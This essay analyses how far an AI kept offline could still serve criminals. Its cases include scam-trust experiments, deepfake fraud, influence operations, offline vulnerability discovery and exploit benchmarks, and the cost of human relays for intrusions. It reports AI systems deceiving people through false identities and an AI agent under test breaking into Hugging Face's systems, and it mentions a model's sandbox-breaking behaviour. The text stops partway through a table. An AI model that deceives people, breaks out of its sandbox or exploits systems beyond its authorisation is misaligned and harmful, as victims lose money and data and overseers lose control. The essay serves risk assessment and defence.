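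Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could run the trust-building stage alone. Volunteers agreed to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) installed it for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

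The size of the gap is uncertain because the trial had so few volunteers. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a working scammer's experience, and the AI and the humans recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than handing over one's savings. The trial is still good evidence that an AI can win someone's trust over a week of texting.

The agent delayed its replies by minutes, because instant answers would have given it away, and it went offline overnight. Some of its work needed even less speed, such as summarising earlier conversations and loading a new agenda at the start of each day. An isolated AI could do this part with one trip across the gap each morning.

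The replies are harder to batch. To test content filters, the researchers generated romance-baiting conversations based on a scammers' playbook, with 30 to 50 turns a day. If someone has to carry each message across an air gap, a single victim could take up much of that person's day. The researchers did not vary the delay in their trial, so the results don't show how slow replies could become before victims lost interest. A scammer can invent a busy job or a different time zone to excuse some slowness, but the scheme depends on the scammer becoming part of the victim's daily life.

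Taking the money requires faster reactions. All 145 insiders said senior specialists handle this stage because it requires improvisation and immediate answers when a victim hesitates. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if AI takes over the rest. If they are right, the air gap interferes least with the stages criminals most want to automate, and criminals prefer to have people handle the stage that needs immediate answers.

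### Live calls and the Arup fraud

A phone call allows almost no delay. *ScamAgents* (2025) describes an AI agent that simulates entire scam calls, including fake prize notifications and medical insurance checks. It plans the conversation, remembers what the other person has said and turns its answers into speech without continuous human input. An air-gapped AI could not do this with a real victim, who would hang up while waiting for someone to carry the next reply from the offline machine.

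An offline AI could write a script for a human caller, with answers to likely objections, but the caller would have to improvise whenever the victim said something unexpected. For video, a person can speak while a face-swapping program changes their appearance, as romance scammers already do in short calls meant to prove their identity. The program does not make plans of its own, so a group can connect it to the internet while keeping its powerful AI offline.

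The best-known video fraud did not need a live AI. In January 2024, someone posing as the British finance chief of a multinational firm emailed an employee in Hong Kong about a confidential transaction. The employee had doubts, but joined a video conference with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Fortune (2024) identified the firm as Arup, an engineering and design company.

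Police superintendent Baron Chan said within days that the video was a recording and that the fake participants had no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government repeated this to the city's legislature in June 2024, in *LCQ9*. Police believed that the criminals had made the recording from public videos of the finance chief. The fake finance chief gave some instructions and then made an excuse to end the meeting, and the criminals sent the rest by instant message.

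An air-gapped computer could have produced the video if somebody had first downloaded the public clips on another computer. People still had to be online to send the invitation, play the recording and exchange messages with the employee. But only the AI work needed much computing power, and it was finished before the meeting began.

A fraud similar to the one at Arup took place in May 2024. An employee of a trading company joined a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with a fake finance chief and transferred almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong government said police believed the criminals had again played altered footage.

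Recorded video works only if the victim doesn't test it. According to The Standard, Chan said scammers usually claim to be very busy and leave right after giving instructions so that nobody asks for details. Police now advise people to ask the other person to turn their head or answer questions a stranger couldn't. If finance departments make a habit of this, recordings will stop working and criminals will need systems that can respond live.

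### An experiment with a person in between

Influence operations try to change what people believe or how they vote, usually while hiding who is behind them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how persuasive AI could be on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

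For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best. A researcher then reviewed the chosen reply, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, states that they checked every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. They told the forum's moderators the same in a message that Retraction Watch reproduced in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

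| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had a profile of the person who wrote it | 18% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary human commenters | 3% |

The AI was therefore persuasive even though a person read everything it wrote. Its persuasiveness didn't depend on very fast replies either. The accounts waited at least ten minutes before posting, typically about fifteen and sometimes as long as three hours. The AI kept its advantage when the researchers accounted for how soon each comment appeared.

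The profile made almost no difference, so an isolated AI would have needed only the text of the post, usually a few paragraphs. A person could have carried that in and carried one reply out. But the researchers excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the models' training data ended around then. An air-gapped AI would also not know about recent events unless someone kept bringing in news.

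The accounts posted 1,783 comments in roughly four months, or about 15 a day, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. One person could read that many in a morning, but could not keep up with the output of thousands of accounts.

The success rates are probably higher than an AI would achieve elsewhere, because people on this forum ask for counterarguments. The researchers also discarded all posts that their writers later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061 posts. Ordinary commenters are a weak comparison, but the two more successful versions of the AI ranked above at least 96% of the forum's most experienced debaters.

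The researchers' review did not stop the AI from lying about itself. According to 404 Media, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor in some comments and a Black person who opposed Black Lives Matter in others. The researchers were checking for harmful text and evidently didn't consider invented identities harmful enough to remove. Criminals would approve such lies even more readily, since they want the AI to deceive people.

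### Networks of accounts that react

The strongest case that influence operations need a live connection comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. The agents work across several platforms with minimal human oversight.

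Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat similar messages on a schedule, which makes them easier to detect. A swarm could place different personas in different communities, each with its own style and history, and make them all appear to reach the same opinion independently. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. It can mislead people because they judge what is normal or credible partly by what others seem to think. A hundred strangers who independently agree are some evidence that a claim is true, but a hundred accounts run by one operator are no more evidence than a single account.

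The swarm's agents might also try many versions of a message, measure which ones attract attention, and spread those much faster than a human team could. Hacking depends on a live connection because it requires the same cycle of acting, observing and revising.

An air-gapped AI could still write conversations between the group's own personas weeks ahead, including their arguments, jokes and gradual changes of mind, because the group controls both sides. The script would fail when a real person joined in with an unexpected question, or when a news event made the topic irrelevant.

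It is unclear whether those reactions would make a campaign more effective. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, markets and governments respond. They also cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that the operation was limited partly by the cost and slow pace of human work, and that AI could remove those limits. But the operation may have struggled mainly because strangers with no reputation find it hard to get attention, in which case faster replies would help much less.

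OpenAI's threat reports fit the second explanation better. The company grades the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity confined to a single platform, to six. These are some of its ratings from 2026:

| Operation | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against US tariffs | Social media posts | 1 |
| Iranian fake journalists, social media activity | Posts and batches of comments | 2 |
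| Russian-run fake Israeli institute | Website promoted through social media | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists, published work | Articles in real news outlets | 4 |
| Russian-run fake think-tank in Latin America | Interviews and reports by local staff | 5 |

The low ratings mostly went to social media campaigns. One was a second Chinese campaign, about the electricity use of US data centres, whose personas were meant to interact so that their messages would spread and seem genuine. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that OpenAI judged that both Chinese campaigns got little or no authentic engagement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the fake Israeli institute also attracted few views.

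The two most successful efforts were slow. One was a Russian operation in Latin America, whose local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets under seven invented names. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, OpenAI has studied about 30 influence operations since early 2024 and found that those that got into traditional media tended to reach more people than those limited to social media. An air-gapped AI could edit an article or draft a pitch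 almost as easily as ChatGPT did.

Large numbers of fake accounts also attracted few readers in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, estimated that about one in nine posts on six closely watched races came from fake accounts. Posts by real users still received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Cyabra had no evidence that the fake accounts had changed any votes.

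A prepared video did much better during the same campaign. A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 posted two fake videos about a Senate candidate from a new account with few followers. Fifteen automated accounts shared the post immediately, but the large accounts that gave it an audience shared it about 12 hours later. One video reached roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Researchers think the operation used AI to make the videos, but no AI had to respond to anyone as the videos spread.

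Views and ratings measure attention, which is easier to count than a change of opinion. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. That uncertainty applies to both widely viewed videos and networks of chatting accounts.

These cases also don't show that a real swarm would fail, because people directed most of the work in the operations OpenAI described. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) reported that the parts of a swarm were emerging, but that nobody had yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its own models, so a swarm run on a self-trained AI might never appear in its reports.

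## What could an AI that never goes online still do for a criminal group?

Much of the work behind online crime happens before anyone touches a victim's computer, or after the criminals have left it. An AI needs only a copy of a program to look for flaws in it. It can also write exploits, prepare malware and sort stolen files offline. If the AI does this work well, a group could keep it offline and still make money from it.

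Finding a flaw in a program takes the same cycle of acting, observing and revising as breaking into a network. But the AI can run the whole cycle on its own machine, because a copy of the program responds just as the original does. It can crash the copy repeatedly without any defender noticing.

### Finding flaws in a copy

Anthropic's researchers already have their models search for security flaws offline. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code in a container with no access to the internet or other systems, then asked Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test each guess and wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers gave each copy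 of the model a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw, and had a final copy check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Professional testers reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. One of the flaws was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

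Isolation hardly limited the model because most of these flaws were errors in how a program handles memory, which standard testing tools detect almost perfectly. The model could therefore check each guess reliably without leaving the container. Flaws in a program's logic are harder to confirm. For example, a login page that lets the wrong person in doesn't crash, so the model has to work out what the developer intended.

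Companies sell many programs without their source code, but this is less of an obstacle to finding flaws than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and search it for flaws, all offline. They found flaws and exploits in commercial browsers and operating systems this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a later model solved 88% of the tasks in a test of understanding programs without their source code at the first attempt, and 99.2% within four attempts.

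A group cannot copy software that runs only on a company's own servers, such as a bank's payment system, so an air-gapped AI cannot study that software's code. If the group knows which database or operating system the software runs on, the AI can study that instead.

Models also do less well when nobody has told them that a flaw exists. Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The security company Irregular instead tests models on real phones, databases and networks, without planting any flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category.

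In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that established criminals had joined forces to plan a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. Google had high confidence that an AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the code of a popular open-source tool for managing computers, so an AI could have found it offline by reading a downloaded copy.

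The exploit bypassed only the second step of a two-step login, so the criminals would still have needed to get valid passwords some other way. Google alerted the developers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

### Turning flaws into exploits

Knowing about a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to exploit flaws with 898 tasks built from real ones. Of these tasks, 520 involved ordinary programs, 193 involved the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and 185 involved V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages.

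In each task, an agent receives a program, its source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must write an exploit that uses the flaw to run code without permission and read a secret string. Another AI checks that the agent used the intended flaw. The agent can try its exploit repeatedly on a test machine and have the machine reset after a failure. A group could give an isolated AI the same conditions with a spare computer.

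The models had two hours per task, with common security defences switched off. Each model then retried the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the test allowed only two hours and a single attempt, which understates what the best models could do. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. A criminal group whose AI runs on its own computers could leave it working for weeks.

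Scores have since more than doubled. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4% when OpenAI ran it without a time limit, and Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The comparison is rough because the time limits and number of tasks differ. Some tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw can lead to a working exploit.

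An isolated AI could also use other people's discoveries by working backwards from published fixes, as exploit_agent did. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The researchers describe two of these exploits in detail. Each took less than a day, and one cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. Somebody would have to carry each new fix to an air-gapped AI, but fixes are usually small files.

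### Malware, deceptive media and stolen data

Malware is software, so an AI can write and test it on isolated machines. Google found two malicious programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, in which an AI had written large amounts of harmless code to hide the harmful part. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places only to look ordinary. An offline AI could write such padding just as easily.

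Other malware needs an AI while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, sends a description of what is on the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the next tap or swipe. An isolated AI could write a backdoor like this but couldn't operate it. The group could connect a small, well-understood model to the internet for that job and keep its powerful AI offline, but it would then have to rely on the small model during the attack.

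A group can make fake audio and video recordings offline once it has the raw material, as the Arup fraud showed. Google also described a pro-Russian campaign that appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists and added false speech to genuine footage.

An offline AI is particularly well suited to sorting stolen data, because most of the data only has to move onto its computer, not off it. A thief who copies a company's files may have millions of documents and no idea which ones matter. The AI can read them and produce a few pages listing the trade secrets, embarrassing emails and passwords. A gigabyte of plain text is roughly 250 million tokens, so one small computer might take a long time to process it, with or without an internet connection.

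The thieves would have to choose what to copy without the AI's help, and the sorted files may be hard to sell. *php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to turn into money, and that this is one reason criminals exploit far fewer flaws than they could.

### Selling the results

A group can avoid running live attacks by selling flaws, exploits or finished malware to others, who then do the part of the attack that needs an internet connection.

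ExploitBench, which David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd helped to create, tests exploit writing on 41 known flaws in V8. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program using 21 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* quotes Brumley as saying that Google could pay up to $10,000 for an exploit of this kind if nobody had published one before. The full test of 122 runs cost about $36,428, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, or about $300 a run and roughly $2,000 for each flaw the model fully exploited.

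Google's reward is a legal payment for helping to fix the browser. Brokers who supply governments offer far more for complete attacks on flaws that nobody else knows about. One of them, Crowdfense, advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day in 2024. Criminals rarely publish what they pay, and an advertised maximum is weak evidence of the typical price. But even the lowest of these figures is several times the cost of the computing.

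Exploit buyers care about reliability as well as novelty. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, so an exploit that crashes the target half the time is worth much less. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended on luck. An isolated AI can do well at making exploits more reliable because it can test each version on thousands of copies of the target.

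Some thefts need so little contact with the victim that the group might carry them out itself instead of finding a buyer. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues had models attack local copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Anyone can copy what is on a public blockchain, so an offline AI could rehearse on a close copy of the real contract, and a person would then carry out a short set of instructions. In the meantime, the contract's balance could change or another thief could take the money.

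Competition would also affect sales of flaws. A security firm told Anthropic that, of the confirmed flaws Mythos found, one in six had been missed by all the other leading models it tested. At least one other model therefore found each of the rest, and defenders can use those models too. A criminal group with an AI of similar ability would mostly be selling flaws that someone else might soon report.

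### When the copy differs from the target

Carlini and colleagues note that their Linux exploits would probably stop working if somebody rebuilt the same kernel with different settings. To test how much work it takes to adapt an exploit, Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws of October 2026 and asked them to make it work against a differently configured server, which they could reach only through a network. Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol just over six. GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, produced an exploit that ran on a local copy but hadn't succeeded against the real target after 20 hours.

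The two successful models could probe the server and see how it responded, which an air-gapped AI could not do. In a less controlled trial, though, Mythos 5.1 needed only one good reading from an unfamiliar server to identify the exact version of its software. About 40 minutes later it had a complete exploit working on a near-identical copy. A person could carry a single reading like that across an air gap. The exploit never worked on the real server, because other people were also attacking that server and kept crashing it.

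An exploit can also collect some information about its target when it runs. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that an attacker could use only with two facts about the particular server. It discovered that many servers would give both to anyone who requested them, so it wrote an exploit that makes the request. An isolated AI can prepare for missing information in this way whenever it knows in advance what will be missing, but it can't prepare for a security product it doesn't know exists.

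An air-gapped AI's information also goes out of date, because it has only a snapshot of its targets' software and settings while the real targets keep changing. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular has to record the exact software versions and settings for every test, because updates and changed settings would otherwise alter the difficulty from week to week.

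OpenAI's results suggest that a model can do much worse against newer software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench flaws but 39% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Age explains only part of the difference, because the model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, and some of the newer ones may be impossible to exploit fully.

Software fixes can make a finished exploit worthless. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler flaws in the Firefox browser. But software as a whole is repaired slowly. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and many users install fixes late. A group with a large stock of flaws can lose some and still have others to use, but a routine update may wipe out the work of a group that has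 spent months preparing a single exploit for a single victim.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, shows what it takes to prepare an attack that must work without further instructions. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the important computers had no internet connection. It could travel on memory sticks, and its makers expected to have no contact with it once it was inside. The security company Symantec concluded in a 2011 analysis that they had therefore built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm.

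Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days and two stolen digital certificates, which made its files look legitimate. It searched each computer for the Siemens software that programs industrial controllers, then checked whether those controllers ran particular makes of motor drive at particular speeds. If they did, it changed the speeds to damage the centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. It also spread to other machines but did not interfere with their equipment.

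Its makers therefore had to know the plant's equipment in detail before releasing the worm. According to the *New York Times*, they first planted a program that mapped the plant's systems and reported back, then tested the worm on real centrifuges of the same type. Symantec estimated that the code alone may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, and that they would have needed a copy of the industrial equipment for testing. Researchers found several versions from 2009 and 2010, so the makers kept revising the worm after its first release. It may have destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges, but it also spread to about 100,000 computers, which led to its discovery.

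A capable AI could now do much of what those developers did. It couldn't supply the plans of the plant, the spying that confirmed them or the centrifuges for testing. A criminal group would find these much harder to get than a government did. But most criminals don't need to attack a particular victim. An exploit for a common program in its usual configuration will work on some targets, and the group can ignore the rest.

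### Learning the craft offline

An AI could probably learn much about writing exploits without attacking a real system. Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to write them. Carlini and colleagues say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A group could also give its offline AI reference material. Google has seen attackers give a model a digest of more than 85,000 real flaws that a Chinese website collected between 2010 and 2016.

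Breaking into whole networks is harder to practise offline, but simulations have become quite realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute, a British government body, took five months to build it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, with the internet off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

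A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although the models had no passwords. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* notes that the simulation also had no real users, no cloud services and nobody watching for intruders. An AI that practised only on such networks would not learn which of its actions alert a defender. A group could add simulated defenders, but they would behave the way the group or its AI imagined real defenders do.

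How much isolation limits an AI depends on how the AI learns. A language model typically learns from a huge amount of text before anyone uses it, and its weights then stay fixed. Without internet access, it mainly lacks recent information, which people can bring in as files. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning from the results of its own actions, as people do. Such an AI can become skilled only at what it gets to practise.

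An AI loses little by practising some skills offline. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, because the rules of a game like chess are enough to simulate it exactly. A copy of a program is nearly as good for practice, so an AI that learns by trial and error could become extremely skilled at finding software flaws while running on an air-gapped computer. Simulated networks are less accurate, and simulations of how fraud victims behave are mostly guesswork.

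Recordings of real attacks only partly fill this gap. They show how a victim answered a scammer's message, but not how the victim would have answered a different one. A language model can still learn a great deal by imitating these records, but an AI that learns by trial and error needs to try its own ideas. If it practices in poor simulations, it may pick up bad habits. For example, if the simulated defenders never check their logs, it will learn to ignore logs, and more practice will strengthen the habit.

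A brain-like AI that learned from every attempt would get feedback from real systems quickly if it were online. The hacker whom Fagerland watched attacked more than 1,200 online shops in under a month, and such an AI could have learned from each attack. The small group Byrnes has in mind, which trains a brain-like AI from scratch, would therefore have more reason to connect it to the internet than a group with an ordinary language model.

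## Can people carry the AI's output across the gap without losing its speed?

Preparing exploits and sorting stolen files require few trips across the air gap. Someone brings in a program or a batch of documents, and days later takes out an exploit or a summary. Directing an attack in progress requires many more trips, because most steps depend on the result of the previous one. A group that wants its air-gapped AI to run an intrusion therefore needs a human relay, a person who copies the AI's next command to a connected machine, runs it there and brings the result back.

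Having people carry the AI's output across the gap works well for some crimes, but for others it removes most of the advantage of having an AI. The result depends on how long each trip takes, how many trips the crime needs and how many can happen at once.

### Approving and carrying

A "human in the loop" can mean a person doing any of three jobs:

| The person's job | Who sends commands to the victim | Is the AI air-gapped? |
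|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan, then leaves the AI to carry it out | The AI | No |
| Approves each action before the AI takes it | The AI | No |
| Carries each action out and each result back | The person | Yes |

Approving a plan takes hardly any time. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people stepped in at only four to six decision points per target, according to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Unit 42 describes another campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker sent tasks over Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked up targets and their weaknesses, found exploit tools and began attacks without further help. But the confirmed damage came from exploits the hacker ran by hand.

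Having a person approve every action is much slower. It is also less safe than an air gap, because the AI's computer is still connected and software holds back each command until someone approves it. If that software has a flaw, or someone sets it up wrongly, commands can go out without approval.

Only having a person carry the output keeps the AI's computer physically separate from the internet. But that person has to spend time on every action, including thousands of trivial ones that a person approving actions could let through in a single decision.

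### How much time the carrying takes

Relay time is the time a person needs for one round trip: moving a command to the connected machine, running it, and bringing back the result. Two formulas give the approximate cost:

elapsed time ≈ D × (machine time + relay time)

labour = N × relay time

N is the total number of actions. D is the length of the longest chain of actions in which each depends on the result of the one before it. Machine time is the time the AI takes to choose an action plus the time the target takes to respond.

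The two numbers can be very different. Checking 1,000 computers for the same flaw takes 1,000 actions, but none depends on another, so D is 1. Working through a network from one machine to the next might take 50 actions, but if each depends on the last, D is also 50. With a relay time of one minute, a large enough team could relay all 1,000 checks in about a minute. The 50 dependent steps would take at least 50 minutes however many people helped.

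All the examples below assume one minute per trip. This favours the relay, because a minute is little time to copy a file to a memory stick, move it, run a command, save the output and return. Three-minute trips would triple both the labour and the delay that carrying adds.

In July 2026, Amazon recorded an AI agent's attack on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to observe attackers. The agent broke in and finished in 12 minutes 42 seconds. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as saying that the decoy logged 94 events and that the agent could respond in less than half a second. The attack averaged about eight seconds per event. If each event had been a separate action that needed a one-minute trip across the gap, the attack would have taken 94 × 68 seconds, or about 1 hour 47 minutes. Some events probably belonged to the same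 action, so the real delay would have been shorter.

If each trip across the gap takes one minute, a single chain of actions cannot exceed 60 actions an hour. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says human hackers run up to 40 commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. An AI that depended on a relay would be at most 1.5 times as fast as a human hacker, and at most 1/25 as fast as a connected agent. It could still be worth using if it chose its commands well enough to need far fewer of them.

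### Why a faster AI would not help much

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on human steps, and k is how many times faster the AI does the rest. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, including 10 hours on steps that still need a person. If an AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster than before.

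| Share of original time spent on human steps | Speed-up if the AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Once people account for a tenth of the original time, making the AI ten times faster barely changes the result. A group with a slow relay would gain little from training a faster AI, but could gain from one that needs fewer steps.

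Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002. This is a share of effort during the campaign, but Amdahl's law uses shares of the time that the same work would have taken without AI, so the estimate doesn't give a value for h. If it did, a machine 100 times faster would speed up the work roughly five to nine times.

The law also assumes that the human steps take no longer than before, but an air gap adds trips that a hacker typing commands on a connected machine doesn't have to make. If the job in the 100-hour example needed 2,400 one-minute trips, they would add 40 hours, and the speed-up would fall from nine times to just under two. With 6,000 trips, the job would take about 111 hours, which is longer than it would take without the AI.

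### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists more than 17,000 recorded events and describes an attack that spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Carrying 17,000 actions across the gap at one minute each would take one person about 283 hours. Six people working at all times could finish in about 47 hours, roughly a weekend, which would require 18 people on eight-hour shifts.

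This works only if all six people nearly always have something to carry. If each action depended on the one before, only one person could carry at a time, and carrying everything would take almost 12 days.

The real attack fell between these extremes. Hugging Face said the agent worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so at least some of its actions ran in parallel. The event count is not enough to work out how many steps the longest chain contained.

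The company later published a fuller timeline. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The daily counts are in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026):

| Date | Recovered actions | Hours of carrying at one minute each |
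|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 63 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 19 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 128 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 65 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 19 |

On the busiest day, the agent took an action about every 11 seconds. Keeping up would have required more than five people carrying its output across the gap without a pause, while one person could have managed the day before. A group that hired enough people for the average day would have fallen behind just as the attack reached the company's internal network. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that covers only the roughly 17,600 actions investigators could recover, so the real total may be higher.

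At an assumed $20 an hour, 283 hours of carrying would cost less than $6,000, which is little for access to a major company's internal systems. The delay could have been a bigger problem, because Hugging Face cut off the agent's access after about two and a half days, or 3,600 minutes. At one minute per step, a relayed attack would have run out of time if the longest chain inside the company had more than 3,600 steps. Hiring more people wouldn't have helped, because each step in a chain depends on the one before.

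### The 1,200 online shops

By contrast, the hacker who sent agents against more than 1,200 online shops would have needed 120,000 trips if each attempt took 100 actions (an assumption, since the number isn't known). Those trips would have taken 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. Spread over the three weeks or so that the campaign had been running, they would have kept four people busy at every moment.

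At an assumed $5 an hour, the labour would have cost $10,000, twice Fagerland's estimate for the tokens. Relays would have raised the cost of each breach from about $50 to about $150, which a criminal who sells stolen card details might accept. The delay would have been small, because a hundred one-minute trips would have added 1 hour 40 minutes to an intrusion that took around 23 hours.

But 100 actions is probably too low, because it would mean that an agent acted only once every 14 minutes during a 23-hour intrusion. At one action a minute, the intrusion would take 1,380 actions. If every site took that many, the labour would come to 27,600 hours and the wages to $138,000, about 28 times the cost of the tokens. Unsuccessful attempts may have been shorter, which would lower these totals.

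The hacker also attacked many shops at once, so if a relay was slow and one shop's owner noticed the intrusion, the agents could continue with the others. Criminals who attack many interchangeable victims can therefore solve most of the relay problem with money, although this may cost more than the crime earns. Delay is a bigger risk for a group that wants one particular victim.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

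Security companies measure how quickly intruders move by breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) defines it as the period between an intruder's first access and their move onto another system. The company's average for criminal intrusions has fallen steadily. Columbus gives 1 hour 58 minutes from its 2018 report, and Palmer (2026), in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, gives the more recent figures:

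| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
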